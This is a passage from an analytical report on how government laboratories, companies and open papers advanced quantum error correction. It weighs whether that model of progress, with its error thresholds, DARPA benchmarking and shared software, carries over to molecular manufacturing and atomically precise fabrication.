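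The best test of whether organisation or chemistry explains the slow progress in mechanosynthesis would be to fund a full-time team for about ten years and count its reliable reactions. CBN Nano Technologies comes close to this test. By mid-2026 it had about four reliable reactions, and its longest sequences were nine or ten steps. The company published all of them within six months, so the publication dates don't show how quickly it discovered them. If the first reaction worked in 2020, progress has been slow and the chemistry is probably the main obstacle. If the company spent seven years building the equipment and then got four reactions in quick succession, the organisational explanation looks much stronger. The company could settle this by publishing the dates of its experiments.

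## How did government laboratories, companies and open papers each advance quantum computing?

Government laboratories ran some of the first quantum computing experiments, and government agencies funded the field through two decades when nobody could sell a useful machine. Companies later built processors too complicated for most university groups, while free online papers gave everyone the same theory to work from. Nobody managed the whole effort, but from the late 1990s researchers shared the numerical target of getting their hardware's error rate below a certain threshold.

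### Shor's algorithm and the first gates

Richard Feynman helped start quantum computing too. In a 1981 talk he pointed out that ordinary computers struggle to simulate quantum physics, and suggested building computers out of quantum parts. A qubit can hold a combination of 0 and 1, and a quantum computer makes many of these combinations interfere so that wrong answers tend to cancel out. For more than a decade, quantum computing interested few people besides theorists.

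In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers quickly. Much of the world's encryption is secure only because ordinary computers can't do this, so governments had a strong reason to find out whether anyone could build such a machine.

Many physicists thought that nobody could build a working quantum computer. Stray heat or vibration easily corrupts a qubit, and measuring the qubit to check for damage destroys the information it holds. Shor in 1995 and Andrew Steane of Oxford in 1996 got around this by spreading the information in one qubit over several and measuring only whether those qubits agreed with each other, which reveals an error without revealing the information. Soon afterwards several groups, including one at the US government's Los Alamos laboratory, proved that if each part fails rarely enough, adding more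 parts can make the whole computer as reliable as one likes. This result is called the threshold theorem.

The theorem turned a vague dispute about feasibility into something experiments could measure. It assumes that errors are mostly independent of one another, and it didn't show how to make good enough parts.

The first experiments came quickly. In May 1995 Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller of the University of Innsbruck published a scheme for computing with trapped ions, which are electrically charged atoms held in place by electric fields. By December Christopher Monroe, David Wineland and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, had demonstrated a basic two-qubit logic gate using a single beryllium ion. The ion's internal state served as one qubit and its motion as the other.

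NIST managed this in seven months because Wineland's group had spent more than 15 years learning to trap and cool ions, mainly to build better atomic clocks. So a permanent government laboratory already had the right equipment and people, even though it had a different job. Caltech could do such work too, and a group there published a related gate for particles of light in the same journal issue.

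### Intelligence agencies and their roadmap

The National Security Agency was supporting quantum computing by the mid-1990s, largely through the US Army's research office. In 2001 DARPA began a five-year programme worth about $100 million. The intelligence agencies' research funder, the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), published a roadmap in 2002 and updated it in 2004.

ARDA asked a panel of researchers to write the roadmap. They compared trapped ions, superconducting circuits, neutral atoms and several other kinds of hardware against the same list of requirements, drawn up by David DiVincenzo of IBM. They also set common goals. By 2007, researchers were to repeatedly correct errors in a logical qubit, whose information is spread over several physical qubits. By 2012, they were to run a code with one layer of error correction inside another.

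The roadmap's dates were optimistic. Google did not report until 2023 that a larger surface code, the leading error-correction scheme, had protected information better than a smaller one, and the improvement was slight. But rival groups could still use the roadmap to decide what to measure, and it left the choice of hardware open. Most of the money went to academic groups and government laboratories, so the effort mixed the two systems. Agencies set the direction and reviewed progress, while professors and their students did much of the work.

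Spending stayed modest for a long time. A 2016 White House report put federal funding for all quantum information research, including sensors and communications, at around $200 million a year.

### The error-correction threshold

The surface code works like this:

1. Arrange the physical qubits in a grid, with about half of them storing data and the rest acting as checkers.
2. Have each checker repeatedly compare the data qubits next to it, without measuring any of them individually.
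3. Look for changes in the results, which indicate an error nearby.
4. Use an ordinary computer program, called a decoder, to work out which errors most likely caused the pattern, and allow for them in the final answer.

The code's "distance", *d*, measures how much protection it gives. A distance-7 code can correct any three errors in a cycle, so it takes at least four to fool the decoder, or (*d* + 1)/2 in general. If errors are independent and each happens with probability *p*, the chance of four together is roughly proportional to *p*⁴. This leads to the usual scaling formula:

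logical error rate ≈ A × (*p* / *p*ₜₕ)^((*d* + 1)/2)

Here *p*ₜₕ is the threshold and A is a constant. If the physical error rate is half the threshold, raising the distance by two halves the logical error rate. If the physical error rate is twice the threshold, the same change doubles the logical error rate, because the extra qubits introduce errors faster than the code can correct them.

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reports a distance-7 code with a logical error rate of 0.143% per cycle. Each increase of two in distance divided the rate by 2.14. Reducing it to one in a million, a factor of 1,430, would take ten such increases, to distance 27. A surface code needs 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits, so one logical qubit would need 1,457 of them. If Google halved its physical error rate, the calculated distance would fall to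 15, and the number of physical qubits would fall by more than two-thirds, to 449.

The threshold wasn't always within reach. *Surface codes* (Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues, 2012) describes how theorists improved on Alexei Kitaev's idea of placing qubits on the surface of a doughnut. Others flattened the doughnut into a sheet, and Robert Raussendorf and co-workers found a way to compute on a single sheet with a threshold of 0.75%. By 2012 the threshold was about 1%. Some rival codes on a similar flat grid required error rates of around 0.002%, which no laboratory could expect to reach soon.

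A group with only two qubits could now measure how often its gates failed and see how far it was from the 1% threshold. A funder could compare ions and superconducting circuits in the same way. The threshold depends on the error-correcting code and the type of error, but it was similar enough across machines to give everyone a common goal.

Reducing the error rate to 1% would not be enough. Fowler and colleagues calculated that even with errors at a tenth of the threshold, factoring a 2,000-bit number would take about 27 hours and a billion physical qubits. About 58 million of those qubits would hold the data, and most of the rest would prepare special states that the gates use up.

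### From universities to Google, IBM and start-ups

Superconducting qubits came from academic and company research. In the mid-1980s, John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an electrical circuit can behave like a single quantum particle. They received the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. Researchers at the Japanese company NEC made the first superconducting qubit in 1999. A Yale group introduced a more stable design, the transmon, in 2007, and Google and IBM adopted it.

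Martinis worked at NIST before moving to the University of California, Santa Barbara, where the intelligence agencies helped fund the Martinis group. Martinis and Austin Fowler also helped write the 2012 surface-code guide. In April 2014 the Santa Barbara group reported two-qubit gates that were up to 99.4% accurate, with errors below the 1% threshold. Google hired Martinis and much of the team five months later, and Fowler also joined.

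Google was therefore acquiring a working approach and the people who had developed it. It still took them ten years to go from good gates to a logical qubit clearly below threshold. They had to make over a hundred qubits perform well at the same time and build a decoder that could keep up with a processor completing a cycle every 1.1 microseconds. A company can staff this kind of long engineering project with permanent employees.

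Trapped-ion computing also moved into companies. Monroe, lead author on the 1995 NIST paper, became a professor and in 2015 co-founded IonQ. The industrial company Honeywell built its own ion machines and in 2021 merged that business with a British software firm to form Quantinuum. Academics from Harvard and MIT founded QuEra to work with neutral atoms, and a group from British universities founded PsiQuantum to compute with light.

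IBM's researchers had worked on quantum information since before Shor's algorithm, so the company didn't have to acquire all its expertise from outside. In 2016 it put a five-qubit processor online for anyone to use. The processor was too small for useful calculations, but outsiders could test ideas on real hardware without building their own.

Universities remained important after companies entered the field. In 2023 a Harvard-led group, working with the start-up QuEra, ran calculations on up to 48 logical qubits made from neutral atoms. DARPA had supported the work under a programme intended to solve optimisation problems with uncorrected, error-prone machines, so the programme's best-known result was outside its original plan.

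### The National Quantum Initiative

By the time Congress passed the National Quantum Initiative Act in December 2018, Google, IBM and several start-ups had working quantum processors. The Act authorised about $1.2 billion over five years. Like the National Nanotechnology Initiative, it coordinated agencies that mostly had their own programmes.

The Department of Energy chose five research centres in 2020. They cost $625 million over five years, or $25 million a year each, and in 2025 it announced another $625 million to continue them. The National Science Foundation also funded university institutes, at about $25 million each over five years, and has since made quantum components one of its X-Labs topics. Total federal spending on quantum information research roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, to about $1 billion a year.

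Private funding was growing too. PsiQuantum raised $1 billion in a single round in 2025, more than all five centres together received in their first five years. But the companies depend on shared instruments and doctoral training, which investors don't usually pay for.

It is hard to say how much the Initiative sped up the hardware. Google's route to the threshold began with the team it hired in 2014, so centres that opened in 2020 can't have started it. The centres may have improved materials and the supply of trained people, but those benefits are spread across many projects. The effect of earlier government funding is clearer, because it supported specific groups whose approach companies later took over.

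### The best results by late 2026

In 2024, Google gave the first definitive demonstration of a logical qubit below the threshold. It kept its information for 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the same chip. With a smaller code, the decoder kept up in real time for up to a million cycles.

Other groups have since produced similar evidence on different machines. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), a review of that approach, reports that Atom Computing showed logical errors falling as its code grew. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) describes the same trend in selected patches of a cloud-accessible IBM chip. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) goes beyond storing information, describing a 107-qubit chip that performed a set of logical gates while correcting errors, without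 discarding the runs that went wrong.

Quantinuum has the lowest error rates of these. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) tested a related code on the company's Helios processor, which uses barium ions. In each run they stored a logical qubit for 20 cycles, then checked whether it had survived.

| Code distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Logical error rate per cycle |
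|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 0.055% |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 0.0038% |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 0.0005% |

Each increase in distance divided the error rate by about 12, compared with 2.14 for Google. The last row is based on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be between three and nine in a million. Even at nine in a million, it would be less than a hundredth of Google's rate for the same distance.

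Much of the improvement came from reducing "leakage", in which an ion slips into one of six energy levels that don't represent 0 or 1. A leaked ion can spread errors to its neighbours until something resets it. The researchers used lasers to push leaked ions back, recovering nearly half of them each time. Three rounds reduced leakage by a factor of 6.5 and added no time, because they took place while the machine was cooling and moving its ions. At distance 5, this made the logical error rate eight times lower.

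The difference from Google is even larger in qubits. If the trend continues, a distance-9 code on this type of machine would have an error rate below one in a million with 121 physical qubits, compared with 1,457 in the earlier example. Helios has 98 qubits, so Quantinuum would need a bigger machine to test this.

Google's chip is much faster than Quantinuum's machine, however. Quantinuum's neural-network decoders took a few hundred microseconds per cycle, about ten times faster than necessary, which implies that a cycle lasts a few milliseconds. At three milliseconds each, a million cycles would take 50 minutes on Quantinuum's machine and about a second on Google's chip.

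Storing a qubit is also easier than computing with it. When Lavasani and colleagues ran random two-qubit operations on distance-5 codes, the error rate was about 7 in 100,000 per operation. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) gives the next goal for neutral-atom hardware as a machine that can run a million operations, which requires an error rate of around one in a million. Quantinuum's error rate is still about 70 times that, though a distance-7 code should bring it closer.

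In November 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago reported a calculation on 70 logical qubits. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the calculation used 2,415 logical two-qubit operations and that encoding reduced the error rate to about a tenth of the physical rate. The researchers chose the task because it was beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers, not because anybody needed the answer.

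The scaling formula may also fail at very low error rates. Google tested this with a simpler code that protects against only one type of error at a time, and the logical error rate stopped falling at about one in 10 billion per cycle. About once an hour, a burst of errors affected around 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and the researchers didn't know why. Such bursts break the assumption that errors are independent, so adding qubits in the same area doesn't help much.

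Scott Aaronson wrote at the end of 2025, in the post *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, that each new experimental milestone has made him less worried that large quantum computers are impossible. In a comment on the post, Google's Craig Gidney warned that current machines make so many ordinary errors that rarer, unexpected ones could go unnoticed. Gidney would consider the sceptics beaten at about one error per trillion logical operations, and gave better than 90% odds that some group would reach that rate before 2030.

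### What rivals can reuse

Physicists usually share their results as preprints, papers posted publicly before peer review. Most use arXiv, a free website that began at Los Alamos in 1991 and added a quantum physics section in 1994. Kitaev posted his paper on the doughnut-shaped code there in 1997, but a journal didn't publish it until 2003. By then other theorists had adapted the code to a flat surface and estimated how many errors it could tolerate. If they had waited for the journal, work on the surface code might have started up to six years later.

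Companies also use each other's work. Quantinuum's 2026 experiment depended on Google's Stim, a free program for simulating error-correction circuits, and on Google's decoder, Tesseract. Its error-checking circuit was also a modified Google design. Quantinuum could therefore concentrate on its ions, while Google got evidence that its software worked on a very different machine.

Government programmes have added to this shared knowledge. Before its current initiative, DARPA paid teams to work out what quantum computers might be useful for, and it reports that they posted their papers on arXiv along with open-source code. A start-up can use the papers and code to check whether its planned machine would be large enough for a particular problem.

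Companies share less about how to make the hardware. Google's 2024 paper attributes its longer-lived qubits to "improved fabrication techniques" and two kinds of design change. A competitor learns from this that better qubits are possible and roughly what to change, but would still have to develop a manufacturing process. Manufacturing knowledge is also easier to keep secret than an equation, because much of it depends on particular equipment and experienced staff.

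In 2026 Google also tried to keep some theory secret. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break Bitcoin's encryption in minutes. They argued that it was now prudent to stop publishing the details of better attacks. They withheld their circuits and released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a circuit of a given size exists without seeing it.

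The secret lasted about two months. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, explains that Google's team had already described a key technique in a paper on a different algorithm. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, combined ideas from Google's earlier papers and posted circuits that needed similar resources, with slightly less of one resource than Google's. Someone else found bugs in the proof software, since fixed, that would have let it accept invalid circuits.

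Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly". Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. But this solution was unusually hard to keep secret because most of the clues were already public. A company that had never published the related work, or never announced its result, might have kept the circuits secret for much longer.

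Openly published estimates of the qubits needed to break encryption have probably helped defenders as well as attackers. Aaronson reports in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that a Caltech group estimated code-breaking would need only 25,000 physical qubits, down from millions in the best estimates a year earlier. Organisations that need to replace their encryption can plan better when they know how the estimates are changing. Machines that could break encryption are still a long way off, though. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* compares Google's estimate of 500,000 qubits with the 105 in the company's best processor.

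In October 2026 arXiv limited each author to submitting two new papers a month, as a stopgap against a surge of papers written with AI. This should make little difference to quantum hardware research, because a large experiment may take a year to produce one paper, and any of its authors can submit it. Quantinuum's October paper has 23 authors, who could together submit up to 46 papers a month. Theorists who write many short papers alone are the most likely to notice the limit, but they can post a third paper the following month, which is a short delay compared with the six years that Kitaev's paper took to appear in a journal.

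### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

Many companies were promising useful quantum computers, so in July 2024 DARPA began the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to judge whether any of these machines would be worth more than it cost by 2033. The initiative expanded a smaller pilot programme that was already examining Microsoft and PsiQuantum.

DARPA divides the work into three stages, with these companies taking part on 8 October 2026:

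| Stage | Maximum per company | What happens | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | The company describes a complete machine and why it should work | Google, Quandela |
| B | $15 million | The company plans the research, identifies the risks and specifies prototypes to reduce them | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| C | $300 million | A government team tests whether the machine can be built and will work as intended | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

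Stage A lasts six months and Stage B a year. DARPA had moved 11 companies to Stage B by November 2025. Four of them reached Stage C in October 2026, joining Microsoft and PsiQuantum, while the other seven were still in Stage B.

The initiative checks each company's plan separately. It does not pick a winner, and its stages are not a ranking. Google and Quantinuum have two of the best error-correction results but are in Stages A and B, partly because companies joined at different times, with Google entering only in September 2025. A company can also disappear from the list while it waits for its next contract, so being absent doesn't necessarily mean it failed.

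The six companies in Stage C use six different designs. Atom Computing holds neutral atoms in place with light, IonQ traps ions, and Diraq makes qubits from single electrons in silicon chips. PsiQuantum makes its qubits from light. IBM and Microsoft both use superconductors, but Microsoft is trying to make a type of qubit that inherently resists errors. Silicon Quantum Computing, a Stage B company, positions phosphorus atoms by hydrogen lithography.

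IBM (2026) says independent experts will test its hardware, overall design and systems engineering. All three need checking because a company can have excellent qubits but no practical way to wire up a million of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*, reports that Atom Computing has built systems with more than 1,200 qubits, over ten times as many as Helios, but a machine's usefulness also depends on its error rate and speed.

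Giving all six companies the maximum for Stage C would cost $1.8 billion, or roughly 40% of DARPA's annual budget, which has grown to a little over $4 billion, but DARPA has not promised them that much. The money could pay for a lot of development, but the initiative's main product is a judgement about whether each machine will work. DARPA plans to share its findings with other parts of the US government, and these findings may affect where much larger sums go. In the same week as the October promotions, the Department of War announced a conditional loan commitment of $150 million to PsiQuantum.

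Outside testing is useful in a field with so much marketing. Aaronson accused IonQ of seriously misrepresenting to governments what quantum computers will be good for, and ten months later IonQ reached Stage C. The two judgements don't necessarily conflict, because a company can exaggerate the uses of a machine it is able to build.

However, DARPA's definition of success depends on those uses. Aaronson lists the main known applications as simulating physics and chemistry, breaking encryption and, eventually, modest gains in areas such as optimisation. A machine might work as designed and still cost more than its answers are worth.

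DARPA puts the odds of at least one success by 2033 above 50% because the obstacles differ between companies and types of hardware, so one failure doesn't imply another. If the six companies in Stage C succeeded or failed independently, each would need only an 11% chance of success for the odds of at least one success to reach 50%.

Their chances aren't completely independent. Microsoft is supplying Atom Computing with error-correction codes and help with algorithms, and several companies rely on similar theory and software. If there turn out to be few useful applications, all six could fail the test. DARPA had become more confident by March 2026, when Micah Stoutimore, who runs the initiative, said that success "now seems likely" but that it was unclear which team would achieve it. Stoutimore had been the deputy from the beginning and took over when the founding manager's limited term at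 DARPA ended, so the initiative kept someone who knew how it had judged the earlier plans.

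## Does the quantum computing model carry over to nanotechnology?

Parts of the quantum computing model carry over to molecular manufacturing, but two of the most important do not. Quantum computing had a proof that large machines were possible in principle and a use that governments would support decades before anyone could deliver it, while molecular manufacturing has neither. Like quantum computing, it does have competing designs, and researchers could create a common measure of progress.

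| Feature | Quantum computing | Molecular manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem that scaling is possible | The threshold theorem | Lacks it, but could test whether repair keeps up with mistakes |
| Shared measure of progress | Error rate, compared with the threshold | Lacks it, but could create one |
| Use that governments would pay for early | Code-breaking | Lacks an equally urgent one |
| Products that sell before the final goal | Cloud access, software, special-purpose chips | Has lithography tools, but no products of mechanosynthesis |
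| Rival hardware routes | Many, all meant to do the same job | Has them, but they make different things |
| Large, long-term funding | Three decades, now billions of dollars | Has had long efforts, but only one large one |

### Scaling without a theorem

The case that molecular manufacturing can scale up rests on design calculations. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the smallest assembler in Drexler's *Nanosystems*, a machine made of diamond-like material with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. It could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. At that rate, and with one operation per atom, it would have about an 82% chance of building a flawless copy of itself. Drexler expected more mature machines to make only one error in 10¹⁵ operations. CBN Nano Technologies' first carbon placement fails about 7% of the time, roughly seven million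 times the rate the smallest assembler could tolerate.

Advocates know this is a problem. Freitas and Merkle call the error rate perhaps the most significant limit as such machines get bigger. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) works out how a factory made of many small fabricators could cope with radiation damage and duplicate itself, but it assumes a working fabricator, which nobody has built.

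Quantum computing relies on error correction to cope with faulty parts. Error correction would be easier in one respect when building molecules, because an atom can be inspected without disturbing it, whereas measuring a qubit disturbs it. John Randall of Zyvex Labs argues in the roadmap by Schofield and colleagues that fabrication can become "digital" if it makes or breaks bonds at fixed addresses and can detect and correct errors. Hydrogen lithography already meets these conditions. Robert Wolkow's group in Alberta found two errors in a pattern, a missing hydrogen atom and one that should have been removed, and corrected both.

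A simple model of repair also has a threshold. Suppose each repair leaves behind *m* mistakes on average, including the original mistake if the repair fails. If *m* is below 1, the mistakes die out, and each original mistake takes an average of 1/(1 − *m*) repairs. That is two repairs if *m* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *m* is above 1, mistakes tend to multiply. A laboratory could measure *m* by making a few hundred deliberate mistakes and trying to repair them, but nobody has reported doing this for carbon.

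This model is much weaker than the threshold theorem because it assumes that the operator notices every mistake. Repair alone could reduce a 7% failure rate to one error in 100 million only if inspection missed no more than about one mistake in seven million. Checking the inside of a solid object would be even harder, since a microscope tip reaches only the surface.

Living cells already build molecular machines from instructions, and the enzymes that copy DNA correct many of their own mistakes. Quantum computing never had this kind of evidence. Cells are good evidence that the soft route can work at scale, but much weaker evidence that stiff machines made of diamond can.

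### What a shared measure would have to count

Success rate per operation is the best candidate for a first measure, as hydrogen lithography shows. Phosphorus from phosphine gas ends up in the silicon at only about 63% of the prepared sites. A team at University College London switched to arsine, which supplies arsenic instead, and raised the rate to 97%. That raises the chance of filling four sites correctly from 16% to 89%, and the team made the first flawless two-by-two array. For a hundred sites, the chance rises from practically zero to 5%.

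The arsenic result is also relevant to the argument about organisation. The Zyvex consortium had struggled with phosphorus yields for years, and university chemists funded mainly by British research-council grants found a way around the problem. They still have to show that single arsenic atoms work in an electrical device.

Lyding's top speed for hydrogen lithography is about 1,000 nanometres per second. The roadmap's chapter on scaling up gives 10–20 nanometres per second, or about 100 atoms per second, for the precise mode in current use. Both figures can be right, but a fair measure of speed would count the time needed to produce a finished, inspected structure, including replacing worn tips.

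The repertoire of reactions is the hardest to score. In quantum computing, a handful of basic gates is enough to carry out any calculation, so a team knows when its set is complete. Chemistry has no equivalent general list. A 2008 paper by Freitas and Merkle, described on the wiki diyhpl.us, proposed a minimal set of nine types of tool for diamond alone, with reaction sequences for building diamond and fullerenes. A count of reactions would be easy to inflate, because a team could count the same reaction at two slightly different sites as two. A better measure would be the share of the reactions needed for a particular object that a team can perform.

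A benchmarking programme could combine all three measures by asking for the largest structure a team can build correctly at least half the time. It might work like this:

1. Outside experts draw up target structures and reveal them only on the day, so that teams can't practise a convenient pattern.
2. Each team has a fixed time to build them and reports every attempt, including those it abandons.
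3. A separate laboratory identifies the products, preferably with a different kind of instrument.
4. The team repeats the test on a second machine, to show that the result doesn't depend on one lucky tip.

Such a test would probably be too easy for hydrogen lithography and too hard for carbon at first, so each would need its own targets. It would also need several competitors to help a funder choose between them. Several groups practise hydrogen lithography, but only CBN Nano Technologies has shown much mechanosynthesis, so a funder would have little to compare its results with.

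The routes to molecular manufacturing are harder to compare than those to quantum computing because they have less in common. Trapped ions and superconducting circuits can run the same calculation, which is why Quantinuum could reuse Google's software. A DNA structure floating in water and a chain of carbon on silicon have different uses, and a tool for designing one is little help in designing the other. Molecular manufacturing therefore benefits much less from having rival routes than quantum computing does.

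DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative also assesses whether a machine would be worth its cost. In its slides, DARPA (2025) distinguishes "scientific utility", worth over $10 million, from "industrial utility", worth over $1 billion. A programme for molecular manufacturing could start with the lower threshold and ask each team to describe a complete machine, its first product and a likely buyer. At DARPA's first-stage maximum of $1 million each, reviewing all six designs from the 2023 Foresight workshop would cost up to $6 million, plus the reviewers' time. Most designs would probably fail the review, but the reasons would be useful.

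### Who pays before the machine works

Code-breaking gave governments a reason to fund quantum computing even if success was unlikely, because a rival might succeed first. Breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key is still a separate milestone on DARPA's chart of useful applications. Molecular manufacturing has attracted military money for sensors and clocks, and Canada helped pay for banknotes that nobody could forge. These are real uses, but other technologies compete to meet each of them. The threat to encryption also attracted funding for quantum computing, whereas Richard Smalley feared that scare stories would make nanotechnology lose support.

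Quantum companies can also sell things before they have a machine that corrects its own errors. Q-CTRL, for example, sells software that reduces the effect of errors on existing processors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Q-CTRL raises US$290 million to make quantum computing useful* (2026) puts the company's value at over $1 billion.

Atomic precision has a few early products too:

- **Lithography machines.** Zyvex Labs sells a complete system for removing hydrogen from silicon.
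- **Templates for stamping chips.** Zyvex has shown that a hydrogen pattern can become a template with lines as narrow as 6 nanometres. One slow machine could make a master, and a stamping press could make the copies.
- **Longer-lasting transistors.** Lyding's experiments revealed that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is much harder to knock off silicon. Several large chip makers now use it to slow the ageing of their transistors.

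All three come from hydrogen lithography. The transistor business is by far the largest, but it doesn't require atomic placement, so its profits give chip makers no reason to develop the technique further.

Funding announced for four quantum companies over five weeks came to about $965 million, more than five times what CBN Nano Technologies planned to spend in five years. *Oratomic raises $475M for neutral-atom quantum computing, Universal Quantum nets $100M+* (Dotson, 2026) reported two private investments on 8 October. Q-CTRL announced its $290 million on 12 November. *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (NIST, 2026) reported a government award of up to $100 million a day later.

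### Did the organisation or the result come first?

In quantum computing, theoretical results such as Shor's algorithm and the threshold theorem came before the large programmes, and most companies entered the field later still. Molecular manufacturing can't simply copy the later stages, because investors in quantum computing in 2026 are responding to results that took 30 years to accumulate.

In 1998 the physicist Bruce Kane proposed a quantum computer made from a regular array of phosphorus atoms in silicon. Nobody knew how to build one, although hydrogen lithography already existed. An Australian research centre took up the problem in 2000, and physicists placed the first single phosphorus atoms in 2003. A single-atom transistor followed in 2012, and the company Silicon Quantum Computing was founded in 2017.

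So a precise proposal attracted the funding, and the organisation then produced the experimental result. This is encouraging for people who want to fund molecular manufacturing before all the chemistry works. But Kane had specified a device that people already wanted, and the organisation was a university centre that could work on the problem for more than a decade. A five-year FRO founded in 2000 would have closed seven years before the transistor was built.

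CBN Nano Technologies is the clearest case of organisation coming before a breakthrough, since its owners committed most of the money before anyone had placed carbon this way. Its results show that a field can build a large team without waiting for a breakthrough, but not that other investors would take the same risk.

### Nuclear fusion had most of the same features

Quantum computing looks like a good model partly because it has advanced, and people choose models from fields that have succeeded. Someone choosing a model in 1997 might have picked nuclear fusion for the same reason.

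Fusion had a numerical threshold from 1957, when the British engineer John Lawson published the conditions under which a hot gas would produce more energy than it lost. Researchers tracked progress with a shared measure that combined the gas's density, temperature and ability to hold its heat, and they raised its value roughly ten-thousandfold in about three decades. Governments wanted the energy and declassified much of the research in 1958. Several types of machine competed. In 1997 the European machine JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, two-thirds of the way to breaking even.

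The next big step was ITER, an international reactor that its partners agreed to build in 2006. They hoped to switch it on in about 2016, but under the schedule announced in 2024, experiments with the full fusion fuel are due to start in 2039. The US National Ignition Facility, which takes a rival approach, did better. In December 2022 it produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, ten years after its original target date. However, the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so even this result was far from what a power station would need.

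Fusion therefore had roughly five of the six features in the table, lacking only substantial early sales, and it still ran decades late. A shared measure can improve for a long time without the final product getting close. Similarly, in nanotechnology, DARPA's old molecular electronics programme met its density target with chips that were too unreliable to sell.

Researchers can try again sooner in quantum computing than in fusion. Fusion's main route needed a bigger machine for each major step, and ITER will have taken more than 30 years from agreement to full operation, while Silicon Quantum Computing makes new chips every week. Mechanosynthesis is more like quantum computing in this respect, because its experiments fit in one laboratory and a fresh silicon chip takes minutes to prepare. That may change if a working factory needs thousands of parts before any of them is useful.

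Two fields are too few to establish which features cause progress. A fair test would start with every field that looked like quantum computing in 1998, including those now forgotten, and compare what happened to them. Quantum computing might not count as a success yet. DARPA gives better-than-even odds of a useful machine by 2033, which leaves a considerable chance that nobody will build one by then. So far the model has delivered much lower error rates and a great deal of investment, but no machine whose answers are worth more than it costs to run.

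### Silicon Quantum Computing as a customer for atomic precision

The two fields are directly connected in Sydney, where Silicon Quantum Computing makes its phosphorus qubits by hydrogen lithography. In *SQC Advances to DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Stage B*, the company attributes its place in the second stage to its in-house manufacturing and the quality of its qubits.

Silicon Quantum Computing depends more than any other business on putting single atoms in the right place. It already sells chips for AI and for simulating materials. *Silicon Quantum Computing names W.H. Teh manufacturing chief* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company hired a manufacturing chief who had led Nvidia's US manufacturing.

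The company says it places atoms with an accuracy of 0.13 nanometres, about a third of the spacing between atoms on the silicon surface. That seems to conflict with the 2025 roadmap, in which Joris Keizer and the company's founder, Michelle Simmons, wrote that putting each phosphorus atom on an exact site was "just out of reach". Another chapter of the roadmap gives the accuracy as plus or minus one atomic spacing. The company may have improved its process since then, or its figure may describe where the tip writes rather than where the atom ends up.

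*An 11-qubit atom processor in silicon* (2025) describes a device built from clusters of phosphorus atoms. The atoms in each cluster are within about 3 nanometres of each other and share one electron. The researchers entangled eight of the 11 qubits, meaning that they linked the qubits' quantum states. Machines based on superconductors, ions and neutral atoms have around a hundred qubits or more, so precise placement of atoms has yet to give silicon a lead.

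This demand already helps molecular manufacturing. Quantum researchers need longer-lasting tips, software that detects mistakes and faster ways to write patterns. CBN Nano Technologies also uses hydrogen lithography, to open sites for carbon. In Zyvex Labs' *The World's 1st Sub-Nanometer Resolution Lithography System*, Simmons endorses the company's machine as the first commercial tool for patterning with atomic precision. Some improvements are accidental. According to Zyvex Labs' *Press Releases/News*, researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas were trying to stop tips from crashing when they found that they could remove hydrogen more precisely with the microscope in its imaging mode.

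### Where the two aims part

A quantum chip needs very few atoms in exact positions, whereas a molecular factory would have to control the position of every atom. The 11-qubit processor needs at most 11 exactly placed atoms in its clusters, and ordinary crystal growth supplies the millions of silicon atoms around them.

The speeds required for quantum chips and bulk manufacturing differ just as much. Keizer and Simmons think current methods could make the control circuits for about 1,000 qubits, and that larger chips will need automation and perhaps several tips working at once. If each qubit requires removing ten hydrogen atoms, a tip working at 100 atoms per second could prepare sites for a million qubits in 28 hours, not counting the wiring. Placing a gram of carbon at the same rate would take about 16 trillion years. A chip maker would pay to cut the 28 hours to one, but has no reason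 to pay for the further improvements that bulk manufacturing would need.

Quantum researchers may also find that they don't need atomic precision. Some fire single atoms into silicon with an ion beam, and one type of qubit could tolerate placement errors of up to 15 nanometres. Diraq, the silicon company in DARPA's final stage, makes its qubits with standard chip-making methods and places no individual atoms. If Diraq succeeds and Silicon Quantum Computing doesn't, much of the market for placing atoms exactly could disappear.

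Demand from wider markets could push tool development in the same direction. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories point out in the roadmap that current equipment suits qubits but is too slow for developing other electronics. Many of the uses they propose depend on adding unusually large numbers of atoms to silicon, so coarser patterns would be acceptable in exchange for speed.

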